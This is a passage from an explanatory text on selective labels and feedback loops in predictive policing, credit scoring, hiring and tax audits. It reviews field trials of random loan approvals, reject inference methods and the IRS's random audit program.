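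Reported crime also has a selection problem. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá by Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, who ran hotspot models with reporting rates that varied by district. The models predicted too many hotspots in districts where residents reported a larger share of crimes, and too few where they reported a smaller share. A neighborhood where people report less because they distrust the police could therefore lose protection.

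The comparison group is also a problem because the analysts worked from the same division's crime history as the algorithm. If years of uneven policing had distorted that history, both maps would have reflected the distortion, and the arrests would have looked alike. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop that built up over time. The maps alternated by day within each division, so any extra crimes that officers recorded on an algorithm day were available to both the algorithm and the analyst the next morning. A growing distortion would therefore have affected both kinds of day. To detect it, the department would have needed to assign whole districts to one method for a long period and keep their data separate.

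Even the finding on arrests per crime has more than one possible explanation. Suppose an area has 100 recorded crimes and 10 arrests. If officers spend more time there and notice more, the totals might rise to 200 and 20 even though residents behave as before, and arrests per crime would still be 10%. This is less of a concern for burglary, but the count covered every type of crime.

The numbers were also small. Johnson and colleagues point out that in the Foothill division, arrests of Black people were 4.5 times as high under the algorithm as under the analysts, compared with 1.6 times for Latinos and 1.9 times for white people. In the Southwest division, arrests of Black people and Latinos about doubled while those of white people did not rise. Foothill had few Black arrests and Southwest few white ones, so these differences could be chance, but a test on so few arrests could also easily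 miss a real effect. (In the published version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.)

### Measuring what patrols do to the records

A later study, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), observed part of the loop in a working system. It examined an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where officers received PredPol boxes every shift. On November 20, 2019, the software began to use two more types of crime, which changed the boxes officers saw. It also kept computing the old boxes in the background without showing them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare flagged places that officers knew about with places flagged in the same way that officers did not know about.

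Telling officers about a box reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, against an average of 9.3, with no sign that the crime moved to nearby areas. Calls about gunfire rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase compared with the average of about 0.5. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or that the officers hear the shots themselves. Traffic incidents probably rose too, though the evidence for this is weaker.

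Calls about gunfire were among the model's inputs, so sending police to a place added entries to the data that would send them there again. Lum and Isaac had to assume this link. But the serious crimes were also inputs, and they fell by more than the gunfire calls rose, so the model's inputs dropped overall by roughly 2.5 per 1,000 boxes. A loop with these inputs would tend to correct itself, because a patrolled box accumulates fewer crimes, its predicted rate falls, and the officers go elsewhere. A model trained only on gunfire calls or traffic stops would keep sending officers back to the same boxes. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software counts.

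The listed squares also moved around more than the runaway models would suggest. Of the 1,924 squares that appeared on the original list over about nine months, 83% were on it for 30 or fewer day shifts, and only 6% for more than 100.

Jabri's data included the locations the software recommended but not where officers actually went, and the study measured the immediate effect on crime, not later changes in predictions. However, it found a racial effect that does not depend on a feedback loop. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people did not.

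### Audits of PredPol, and what became of it

The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, after finding the data on an unprotected server. In at least 84% of these places, the most heavily targeted neighborhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. One neighborhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, got 12,187 predictions in under two years, or 19 a day. (The company said that Jacksonville had misused the software by setting too many shifts.)

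A loop would produce such a pattern, but so would an accurate model if more people in those neighborhoods were victims of crime. A study led by one of PredPol's founders described a modified algorithm that would have evened out patrols between racial groups in Indianapolis. PredPol's chief executive rejected it for a similar reason, saying it would have reduced protection where victimization was highest. The Markup had no independent measure of crime to test this against.

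The study also tested whether the predictions affected policing. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in the predicted areas were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one. Officers may often have ignored the predictions, in which case the feedback loop could not have started. Most departments refused to release the data that could show whether they did.

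Plainfield, New Jersey, released data on police patrols. In The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reporters explain that they could score a prediction only if no officer had visited the predicted location. If an officer went there and no crime occurred, either the prediction was wrong or the visit had prevented the crime. Patrols therefore create another kind of missing outcome, because no one can observe what would have happened without them. Plainfield's officers had made so few visits that the reporters first assumed the file was incomplete. According to Gizmodo, fewer than half a percent of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a crime. PredPol, the software's maker, had renamed itself Geolitica by the time The Markup published *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

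Some evidence points to a similar link for software that scores people instead of places. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026), a review by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes an evaluation of Chicago's "heat list" of people at risk of involvement in violence. People on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. Lum and Isaac describe the list as drawing on arrest data, so additional arrests could have kept people on it. But the same people might have been arrested more often than others even without the list. Chicago abandoned it in 2019.

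The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, PredPol's home city, banned predictive policing the same year. R Street reports that stand-alone products have mostly disappeared, while SoundThinking, which took over Geolitica's clients, now sells prediction as part of a larger package. SoundThinking (2025) says that its patrol-planning product more than doubled its customers in 2024, but this sales claim does not show that the product is accurate.

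Federal law enforcement also uses prediction. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes 404 Media's finding that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and tell local police which drivers to stop. If those units learn from the resulting searches, their data also have selective labels.

Nobody knows how strong the feedback loop was in the cities that used PredPol. Jabri's study is the best evidence on how the patrols affected the data, but it covers only one jurisdiction. R Street cites a 2024 review of place-based prediction that screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strictest standard. That standard concerned whether the tools worked, which is easier to test than whether they distorted their own data.

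### Thin credit files

One lender's refusal can hurt a person's chances with other lenders. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025), in *Fintech Innovations in Banking*, list the five components of a FICO score: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and mix of credit types (10%). All five describe a person's dealings with lenders. Income, rent payments and employment do not count. A person who has always been refused credit therefore has little history to score, even if they reliably pay their rent. According to a 2015 estimate, almost 46 million Americans had no credit record, or one too sparse or old to score.

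Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how this affects the accuracy of scores, using credit records for 50 million people. They estimated how rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid in two ways. The first used the applicants' records on other debts, such as car loans. The second used the timing of government examinations of whether banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more readily just before an examination, and these extra loans reveal how marginal applicants repay, much as a lenient judge's decisions reveal how marginal defendants behave.

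For minority and low-income applicants, credit scores were 7% to 9% worse at ranking people who later defaulted below people who did not. Blattner and Nelson found that fitting a separate model for each group hardly helped, even with machine learning. Features of the credit files, including their sparseness, explained about half of the gap. In their model of the mortgage market, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants.

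Random error pushes some scores up and others down, so it may not be obvious why it would lead to more rejections. Suppose two groups repay at 65% on average, and a lender requires 70%. A sensible lender pulls each applicant's estimate toward the group average, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable. For an applicant whose score alone suggests 75%, the lender might go 80% of the way from the average to the score in the group with reliable scores, which gives 73%, and only 40% of the way in the other group, which gives 69%. The first applicant gets the loan and the second does not. (If the average were above the cutoff, unreliable scores would instead help weak applicants to pass.)

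Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been rejected even though lending to them was worthwhile by the lender's own standard. A better formula fitted to the same files would not prevent these mistaken rejections.

It is less certain how long the effects last. Blattner and Nelson suggest the name "credit score hysteresis" for the way unequal access to credit now leads to unequal information later. The mechanism is plausible, but they mainly compare the accuracy of scores between groups. They do not follow wrongly rejected applicants for years to see whether the rejection itself kept their files thin. Using other debts as a substitute also leaves out people with no debts, whom a loop would harm most.

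### Borrowers whom the usual score rejects

Some lenders do accept people with low scores and thin credit files, and their records show how these borrowers repay. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied data from an online lending platform, which they identify in a presentation as Upstart. The platform's model uses education and job history as well as the credit file. Their paper, *Invisible Primes*, compares the model's decisions with those of a conventional model developed by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

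The conventional model would have been 70% more likely to reject applicants. In the later journal version of *Invisible Primes*, the platform approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom conventional models reject. Those who benefited most had short credit histories and low scores but rarely defaulted. According to Di Maggio and colleagues, lending to these borrowers raised the platform's returns and left them better off.

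This is direct evidence that a conventional score rejects good borrowers, because their loan outcomes were observed. However, it covers only people the platform accepted, so the outcomes of those whom both models reject remain unknown. The conventional model was also only a benchmark, and some of the borrowers it rejected might have got a loan from an actual bank.

The journal version attributes the gains mainly to the additional data about each applicant. For example, a lender might have a score band in which half the people have steady jobs and would repay at 85%, while the other half would repay at 45%. If the lender sees only the score and makes trial loans in this band, it will find a repayment rate of 65%. With a cutoff of 70%, it will conclude that it was right to reject everyone. Exploration alone would not have found the better borrowers, because the lender also had to record something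 that distinguished them from the others.

Jagtiani and colleagues found a similar pattern at large banks when they compared lending before and after the banks formed partnerships with technology firms that supply such data and models. After partnering, the banks gave larger credit card limits to people with low or missing scores, and defaults fell among the riskier borrowers with missing scores. For mortgages, defaults fell but the riskier borrowers did not get larger loans. Banks choose when to enter a partnership, so other changes at the same time may explain part of these results, although looser standards alone would normally have raised defaults.

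### Managers and screening software

People who make hiring decisions can get stuck with an early error in the same way as a model. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, the economists Alan Benson and Louis-Pierre Lepage found that managers who had bad early experiences with Black workers went on to hire fewer Black workers. Such a manager gets little new evidence that could correct a bad first impression, which is the same asymmetry as in the example of the bank with ten loans.

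The design has an advantage over most studies of software because luck differs from one manager to the next. If two managers recruit from equally good applicants and one happens to begin with a bad hire, neither a fixed prejudice nor a real difference between groups explains why their hiring later diverges. The comparison is less reliable if the managers differed from the start, because a manager who treats Black workers badly may get poor work from them and also hire fewer of them afterward.

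Screening software is not always trained on the results of its own decisions. In the pymetrics data described earlier, each model was trained on an employer's current staff, so a loop could form only if people it recommended joined that staff and the vendor then trained a new model on them. A general-purpose language model that ranks résumés may never receive the employer's results. Its mistakes can then last just as long, because nothing corrects them, but retraining does not make them grow. If the employer later adjusts the model using the performance of the people it hired, the data for that adjustment has selective labels. An audit that only counts whom the software recommends does not show which of these situations applies.

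### Three causes with the same records

Suppose a bank has accepted very few applicants from one group for ten years, and says that only 60% of those it refused would have repaid, below its cutoff of 70%. The bank may be wrong and lack the outcomes to correct its estimate. Its staff may know that these people would repay but dislike lending to them. Or the bank may be right. In all three cases, its files contain the same applications, refusals and few repaid loans.

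Trial loans would separate the explanations, provided that somebody also watched what the bank did next:

| Why the bank rejects the group | Repayment on trial loans | What the bank does afterward |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks outcomes | 80% | Starts to lend |
| Its staff are prejudiced | 80% | Keeps refusing |
| The group really is riskier | 60% | Keeps refusing |

*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that the average credit score of white Americans is 97 points higher than that of Black Americans at age 30, and 92 points higher at age 60. Such a stable gap could result from early refusals that left people with little credit history, lasting differences in income or wealth that affect repayment, or lenders treating Black customers worse throughout. The gap's persistence is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

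One cause can also lead to another. A prejudiced loan officer may refuse a good borrower, whose file then stays thin, and a later lender with no prejudice may refuse the same person because of the thin file. By then the files differ, so an audit that compares people with equal files will find that the later lender treated everyone alike.

Even trial patrols in randomly chosen districts would not measure crime reliably, because the officers may prevent some burglaries and record some offenses that nobody would otherwise have reported. A police department would need a measure of crime that does not depend on its own patrols, such as a survey of victims. Lenders can measure the missing outcome more easily, because they can observe directly whether a trial loan is repaid.

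## Field trials that accepted some rejected applicants at random

In 2004, managers at one of South Africa's largest small-loan companies suspected that their branch staff were turning away too many good customers. They let two economists run a lottery that gave some rejected applicants a second chance at a loan. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes what happened to the lender and the borrowers.

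### A second look in South Africa

Eight branches took part for two months. Loan officers assessed more than 3,000 first-time applicants as usual and approved about 1,700. They classed 705 of the rejected applicants as clearly bad risks, for reasons such as suspected fraud or heavy debt, and the other 787 as marginal. Only the marginal applicants entered the lottery. For each of them, the officer received a computer message either to approve the loan after all or to let the rejection stand. The chance of an approval message was 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest. The applicants did not know about the lottery.

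The computer selected 325 people for approval, but officers lent to only 172. Management had instructed them to follow the computer, but their pay gave them a reason to avoid risky loans. Like the British loan examiners described earlier, they were held responsible for defaults but not for turning away good customers.

Nearly all the loans ran for four months, with monthly interest of 11.75% of the original amount, or about 200% a year. The table compares them with the first-time loans that the same branches approved as usual. Profits are in rand (then about 6.3 to the dollar), after deducting an allowance for staff time.

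| | Loans to marginal applicants | Ordinary first loans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Profit per loan | 201 | 284 |
| Profit per loan, low credit scores | 197 | 147 |
| Profit per loan, high credit scores | 206 | 321 |

The loans that officers had first refused were profitable, at about $32 each. They seem to have been less profitable than ordinary loans, though the gap could be due to chance. Among applicants with low scores, loans the officers had first approved were less profitable than loans they had first refused. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the officers could identify the better risks in this range.

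A borrower who took 1,000 rand owed 1,470 in total. If the 28.5% who did not repay in full had paid nothing, the lender would have collected only about 5% more than it lent, before staff costs. It actually collected 1.26 rand for every rand it lent, so many of these borrowers must have paid several installments before they stopped. Models that treat every default as a complete loss would have underestimated how much these applicants repaid.

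### What each outcome cost

Exploring earned the lender a profit of about 34,600 rand, or $5,500, from these 172 people, along with a repayment record for each. If the officers had stuck to their first decisions, the lender would have earned nothing from them.

The sample of 172 was large enough to show that loans of this kind were profitable. The margin of error on the average profit per loan was about 95 rand, so the true average probably lay between 106 and 297 rand. In the 2008 version of *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman add that the lender's cost of money would have had to reach 87% a year to eliminate the profit.

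The branches had turned away 787 marginal applicants in two months. If officers had reconsidered all of them and lent to 53%, as they did in the trial, the extra loans would have earned about 84,000 rand. At that rate, a full year of such lending would have earned roughly $80,000. The lender merged into a bank holding company in 2005, before it could act on this result, and Karlan and Zinman do not know whether the new owner relaxed the rules.

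These favorable figures apply only to people whom an officer was willing to accept on a second look. For all 325 people in the lottery's approval group, the full repayment rate could be anywhere from 38% to 85%. About 123 of the 172 borrowers repaid in full, and the range depends on whether none or all of the 153 people whom the officers still refused would have done so.

### What the loans did for the borrowers

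Interviewers reached 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone in the approval group with everyone in the rejection group, whether or not they got a loan. This keeps the comparison fair, but it understates the effect on actual borrowers by about half.

People in the approval group were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, perhaps because a loan could pay for car repairs or other transport to work. Their households were 6 points less likely to report hunger. Their incomes also seem to have been higher, though the evidence for this is weaker. They probably had somewhat worse mental health, mainly more stress. The average effect across all the measures was positive, even at an interest rate of 200%. People in the rejection group had not borrowed the same amount elsewhere.

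A year after applying, the approval group was also about 8 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, which roughly halved the share without one. After two years the difference was still about 7 points. Among people who had scores, the loans had no measurable effect on the score. Blattner and Nelson could only infer that being refused credit keeps a person's file thin, but here a lottery decided who got a second chance, so the difference in the files must come from that decision. Having a score raised an applicant's chance of approval on later applications to this lender by 19%.

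### A lottery inside a credit score

In South Africa, the officers' judgment decided who could enter the lottery and who finally got a loan. A second trial gave most of that work to a score. Karlan and Zinman, in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011), worked with First Macro Bank, which lends to very small businesses on the outskirts of Manila. The bank was replacing its weekly credit committees with software that scored applicants from 0 to 100:

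| Score | Chance of approval | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 0% | 166 |
| 31 to 45 | 60% | 1,601 (both bands together) |
| 46 to 59 | 85% | |
| 60 to 100 | 100% | 391 |

This is an exploring rule for everyone with a score above 30. Loan officers saw only the decision, not the score, and did not know that chance played any part. At a ninth branch, however, an account officer found the underlying files and altered both the lottery results and the applicants' data. After audits uncovered the changes, Karlan and Zinman dropped the branch.

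The software approved 1,272 of the 1,601 people in the two middle bands. About 920 of those approved got loans, typically of $220 for 13 weeks. The others withdrew or failed a later check on their information. A third of the borrowers paid late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans.

Karlan and Zinman don't report the bank's profit. The bank charged more than 60% a year, but borrowers repaid part of the loan every week for 13 weeks, so the interest came to only about 6% to 8% of the amount lent. With 7.4% of loans written off, the bank could have made a small profit or a small loss, depending on how much the defaulters had already paid.

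The bank learned nothing about repayment from the 329 people whom the lottery rejected. If it had wanted only to find out who repays, it could have approved all 1,601. Karlan and Zinman needed the rejected group to measure how loans affect borrowers.

Those effects were less encouraging than in South Africa. After 11 to 22 months, the approval group borrowed more from formal lenders, but its members employed 31% fewer paid workers, and they probably ran slightly fewer businesses and felt slightly worse. They were, however, 10 percentage points more likely to say that they could get 10,000 pesos from family or friends in an emergency. They were also less likely to hold insurance, which suggests that they used credit to cope with bad luck rather than to expand. A trial loan may therefore not benefit the borrower, even one who repays it.

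### The people whom the lotteries left out

Both lotteries excluded the applicants about whom a biased lender would know least. In South Africa, the officers kept 705 of the 1,492 people they had rejected out of the lottery. An officer who was prejudiced against some group could have classed its members as clearly bad risks, and the trial would then have produced no evidence about them. The same could have happened in Manila to a group whose scores were wrongly low, if those scores fell below 31. Karlan and Zinman also report South African profits by credit score but not by race or sex, so the trial shows that officers were too strict at the margin but not which groups they were too strict with.

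The Spanish online lender described earlier went further and lent to 1,967 people without consulting any score. Its random sample therefore covers weak applicants as well as marginal ones. Of this sample, 66% fell badly into arrears, against 39% of ordinary borrowers.

From these two figures we can estimate how the rejected applicants alone would have done, assuming that the random sample and the ordinary borrowers came from similar pools of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues say that the lender normally approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. About 73% of the people it rejected would have fallen badly behind if it approved 20%, and 84% if it approved 40%. The lender was therefore right about most of the people it rejected, but between 16% and 27% of them would have repaid.

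In South Africa, by sharp contrast, applicants just below the cutoff repaid in full 71.5% of the time, and loans to them were profitable. But results for marginal applicants are weak evidence of how people much further below the cutoff would repay, so a lender that extended its trials to them because of the South African profits could lose a lot of money.

### Ways of guessing the missing outcomes

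Random loans to weak applicants are expensive, so lenders have long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. These methods, called reject inference, all start with data on the lender's borrowers, whose outcomes are known, and the features of the applicants it rejected.

The simplest method records every rejected applicant as a default. A slightly less crude method, labeling by cutoff, scores the rejected applicants with a model trained on the borrowers. The lender records those with a predicted default risk above, say, 40% as defaults and the others as repaid, then trains a new model on everyone. The added labels come only from the first model's predictions, so if that model overestimates the risk of some group, the new model will learn the same error.

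Parceling divides the rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns labels at random within each band. If 20% of borrowers in a band defaulted, the lender might assume that rejected applicants in the same band are 1.5 times as likely to default. It would then label a random 30% of them as defaults and the rest as repaid. Because of the randomness, the first model's predictions don't determine each person's label, but the multiplier is a guess.

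Reweighting leaves out the rejected applicants and counts some borrowers more than once. It is the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, with each applicant's chance of acceptance estimated from the lender's past decisions.

The economist James Heckman's correction deals with a different problem, in which staff accept or reject people for reasons that are not in the file. It uses two equations:

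default tendency = *f*<sub>1</sub>(recorded features) + ε<sub>1</sub>

acceptance tendency = *f*<sub>2</sub>(recorded features) + ε<sub>2</sub>

The terms ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> stand for everything outside the record. Suppose an officer accepts someone who looks weak on paper because they made a good impression in person. Then ε<sub>2</sub> is high, and if the impression was right, ε<sub>1</sub> is low. In the two-step version, the lender first fits the acceptance equation and calculates how surprising each borrower's acceptance was. It then adds this surprise to the repayment model as an extra feature, so that the good outcome is not attributed to the person's weak recorded features. The correction does nothing if the two terms are unrelated, as they are when the lender makes every decision by scorecard alone.

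In self-training, the lender labels only the rejected applicants about whom its model is most confident, adds them to the data, retrains the model and repeats the process. Early errors can therefore cause later ones. Kozodoi and colleagues try to limit this by excluding rejected applicants who are very unlike any borrower, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and those who closely resemble borrowers, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression assigns the labels, and the lender then trains a more powerful model based on decision trees on them. The method labels more people as defaults than as repaid, since rejected applicants are riskier on the whole.

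### Testing the guesses on random approvals

Kozodoi and colleagues used the 1,967 random loans in Spain to check these methods. They trained models on the lender's 39,579 ordinary borrowers and 18,047 rejected applicants, then tested them on the random loans. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model rated safest.

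| How the lender treats rejected applicants | Ranking accuracy | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Labels all as defaults | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Labels them from credit bureau scores | 79.8% | 25.1% |
| Labels them by cutoff | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Heckman's correction (two-step) | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
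| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-training | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely changed the share of bad loans, and several raised it. The new self-training method would have avoided about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate the gain at about $3 per loan and call the potential of reject inference modest.

The poor result for Heckman's correction was to be expected, because this lender automated its approvals, which left little room for unrecorded reasons to affect them. In simulations where staff overruled the score for more than about a fifth of applicants, Heckman's correction did better than self-training. It might therefore suit a bank whose officers often use their own judgment.

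The software company Intuit, which lends to small businesses, uses a self-training method. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Combating Sampling Bias* that it could raise approvals by up to 8.8% at a similar default rate, based on an experiment and early results from the live system. Once such a model is live, the lender can see whether some applicants the old model would have refused repay their loans, and so check at least some of the new model's guesses.

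### Why a lender can pick the wrong method

Without random approvals, a lender would have to choose among these methods by testing them on borrowers it had accepted, which can lead it to choose a poor one. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same Spanish data, compared seven methods. Labeling every rejected applicant as a default had the second-best ranking accuracy on accepted borrowers but the worst on the random sample. Across 28 versions of self-training, a version's rank on accepted borrowers had practically no correlation with its rank on the random sample.

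Testing a model only on accepted borrowers also understated its ranking accuracy while overstating how many of its safest-rated applicants were good. A model built without data on rejected applicants had a ranking accuracy of 73% on accepted borrowers and 80% on the random sample, probably because the old score had already removed the obvious bad risks, who are the easiest to rank. But among the 30% of people the model rated safest, 84% of the accepted borrowers were good, compared with 79% in the random sample, so a lender relying on its own borrowers would have underestimated its losses.

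The 2019 study proposes a partial substitute for random loans. A model selects from a pool of past borrowers and rejected applicants, once before a correction and once after, and the lender compares which past borrowers are selected each time. A useful correction should remove more bad borrowers than good ones, and the lender can count both because it knows how its past borrowers repaid. This measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the results on the random sample, so it is much better than having no measure, but a lender relying on it could still easily make the wrong choice.

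Kozodoi and colleagues' 2024 paper offers Bayesian evaluation as another substitute. Suppose a new model would approve 100 people, of whom the lender accepted 60 in the past and rejected 40. Six of the 60 defaulted, so a test on those borrowers alone gives a default rate of 10%. If the old scores implied a 30% risk for the other 40, the method assigns them random outcomes at that rate, repeats this many times and averages the results. This adds about 12 defaults, which raises the overall rate to about 18%.

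Tests on accepted borrowers alone were typically off by 12 percentage points for ranking accuracy and 3.6 points for the share of bad loans. Bayesian evaluation reduced these errors to 1.1 and 1.3 points. But the method only works if the old scores were roughly right on average. If the old model had wrongly given a creditworthy group a 60% risk of default, the invented outcomes would contain the same error, and the evaluation would support continuing to reject the group.

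Better evaluation was worth more than better training. Kozodoi and colleagues considered a lender that uses its estimate of bad loans to decide what share of applicants to approve. They calculate that Bayesian evaluation would add $29.27 per loan, which they call a profit improvement of about 8%. It is really about 8% of the amount lent, and it comes from assumed loan terms rather than the lender's accounts. (It also conflicts with another figure in the paper, a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which on their average loan of $375 would be about $21.)

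Assuming again a $375 loan, 17.33% interest and recovery of half the debt after a default, the lender would lose about $80 per random loan with 66% going bad, or about $158,000 on all 1,967. Even the ordinary loans would lose money on these terms, so the lender probably charged more and lost less. If knowing the true rate of bad loans were worth $20 per loan, the lender would recover the cost of the sample after about 7,900 loans. But a lender can get much of this benefit for free from its old scores. The random loans add evidence of whether those scores can be trusted.

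### A lender that accepted almost everyone

The lender behind the 12,208 British applications described earlier went further: it occasionally accepted nearly every applicant so that it would not have to guess missing outcomes. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, used these records to learn what a much stricter lender would have missed.

The researchers built a score from the Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants. They then divided the ranking into five equal bands. From the highest band to the lowest, the shares who repaid were 89%, 81%, 66%, 53% and 45%.

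Banasik and Crook then imagined a lender that had accepted only the top fifth of applicants. A model trained on those borrowers, with a cutoff chosen from the same data, classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on all five bands. Calling every applicant good would have been right 66.6% of the time, so the model trained on all five bands improved on that baseline by about twice as much.

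About two thirds of the improvement came from the cutoff. When Banasik and Crook kept the model trained on the top fifth but gave it a cutoff that matched the true share of good applicants, it classified 72.6% correctly. To find that cutoff, a lender needs to know only what share of applicants would repay, not which ones.

The statistical corrections did not make up for the missing outcomes. Reweighting lowered the share of applicants classified correctly to 69.2%. A version of Heckman's correction for yes-or-no outcomes made almost no difference, because the unrecorded influences on acceptance and repayment were nearly unrelated. Combining the two methods lowered the share to 56.8%, which was worse than accepting everyone.

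Banasik and Crook explain why reweighting failed. In the training data, 37 accepted people with low estimated chances of acceptance were weighted to represent 4,641 applicants, or about 125 each. These 37 were also unusual, since 31 of them had repaid, so counting each of them 125 times added little information about people who were likely to default.

Including real outcomes for the lower four bands added 5,157 loans to the training data, of which 2,014 went bad. With this data, the lender would have classified about 35 more applicants in every 1,000 correctly. Part of this gain may come simply from having five times as much data. Banasik and Crook give no loan sizes or profits, so the financial cost is unknown.

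A lender that wanted only a better general cutoff could get one for much less money. A random sample of 500 applicants would give the overall repayment rate to within about 4 percentage points. But it would include only about 25 members of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, too few to tell reliably whether that group repays at 70% or 80%. So a sample that corrects the general cutoff can still leave a mistake about a small group uncorrected, unless the lender deliberately includes more of its members.

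### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) routinely explores by auditing some tax returns at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the agency's two kinds of audit. Operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax, so they concentrate on returns that look suspicious. The National Research Program instead draws about 15,000 returns a year at random from groups defined by income and claimed tax credits, and its auditors check each return almost line by line.

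The IRS uses the random audits mainly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which it put at $441 billion a year before late payments and enforcement, and to train one of the main scores it uses to choose operational audits. That score does not use the results of operational audits. If it wrongly rates some kind of return as safe, the random audits can still reveal the mistake, because they do not depend on the score. No lender in these trials had a permanent safeguard like this.

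Part of the burden of random audits falls on people who filed correctly but still have to go through a long examination. Critics have also objected that random audits ignore places where the IRS already knows people underpay. By 2022, the number of random audits had been falling for some years, and there was pressure to cut it further.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Their method starts with a model that predicts the unpaid tax *r* on each return. It converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1:

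score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*r* − κ)</sup>).

κ is the lowest prediction that would still lead to an audit if the IRS audited only the returns with the highest predictions. α controls how much the agency explores. When α is close to zero, every return scores about one half, and the audits are nearly random. When α is large, returns with predictions above κ score close to 1 and those below score close to 0, so nearly all audits go to the returns with the highest predictions. This is Kilbertus and colleagues' logistic rule with an adjustable slope.

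The method then sorts returns with similar scores into groups and draws groups in proportion to their average scores. With three groups of 1,000 returns, average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a budget of 100 audits, the groups get about 10, 30 and 60 audits, chosen at random within each group. Under inverse propensity weighting, a result from the lowest group counts 100 times in the estimate of total unpaid tax, and one from the highest group about 17 times. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average, even if the model's scores are wrong.

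Henderson and colleagues tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as the whole population. Their method brought in about as much revenue as the alternatives and gave unbiased estimates, but those estimates varied more between samples. A purely greedy method also did well on revenue, as theory predicts when cases vary enough, but its estimates of total unpaid tax were badly biased. Even a small amount of random auditing greatly reduced that bias.

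The methods that brought in more revenue also audited more high earners and fewer people whose returns turned out to be correct. A version of the upper-confidence-bound method, which favors returns with uncertain predictions, audited even more high earners because the model's errors were largest for them, but it did not collect more revenue. Henderson and colleagues caution that audits may measure high incomes poorly. If auditors fail to find hidden income, even a random audit records the wrong outcome.

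## Ethical and legal costs of exploratory decisions

A trial loan and a random tax audit both let an institution observe outcomes it would otherwise miss, but only the loan is something people apply for. The institution benefits from the information, as do the people it later treats better as a result. The person whose case supplied the information may end up better or worse off, and sometimes the risk falls on someone who had no part in the decision.

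| Exploratory decision | Effect on the person chosen | Who else may pay | Who may gain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan to someone below the cutoff | Gets the loan they asked for, but may default | The lender | The lender and similar applicants |
| An interview for an unlikely candidate | Gets a chance at a job for a few hours' effort | The employer, or a candidate who loses the place | The employer and similar candidates |
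| Release of a defendant the rule would detain | Goes free before trial | Victims of any new crime | Similar defendants |
| An audit or police visit the rule would not order | Bears cost and intrusion, even if innocent | The public, if officials miss a worse case | The public, and people the rule targets too often |

As the earlier credit-score example showed, a trial loan just below the cutoff can raise the average borrower's score even though the lender expects to lose money. But if 65% of such borrowers repay, the other 35% default and end up with lower scores than if the lender had refused them. Far below the cutoff, both lender and borrower expect to lose, so only the information it provides can justify the loan. In the lending trials, the extra loans seem to have helped people more in South Africa than in Manila, so the evidence on borrowers' wider welfare is mixed.

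Exploration has much smaller downsides when the decision is whom to interview. Suppose an employer has 100 interview places and gives ten of them to unfamiliar candidates with a 5% chance of being hired, instead of familiar ones with a 10% chance. On average, the employer makes 0.5 fewer hires. The ten familiar candidates who lose their interviews are also worse off, because one of them would probably have got a job. If the employer adds ten interviews instead, nobody loses a place, and the extra interviews use a few days of staff time.

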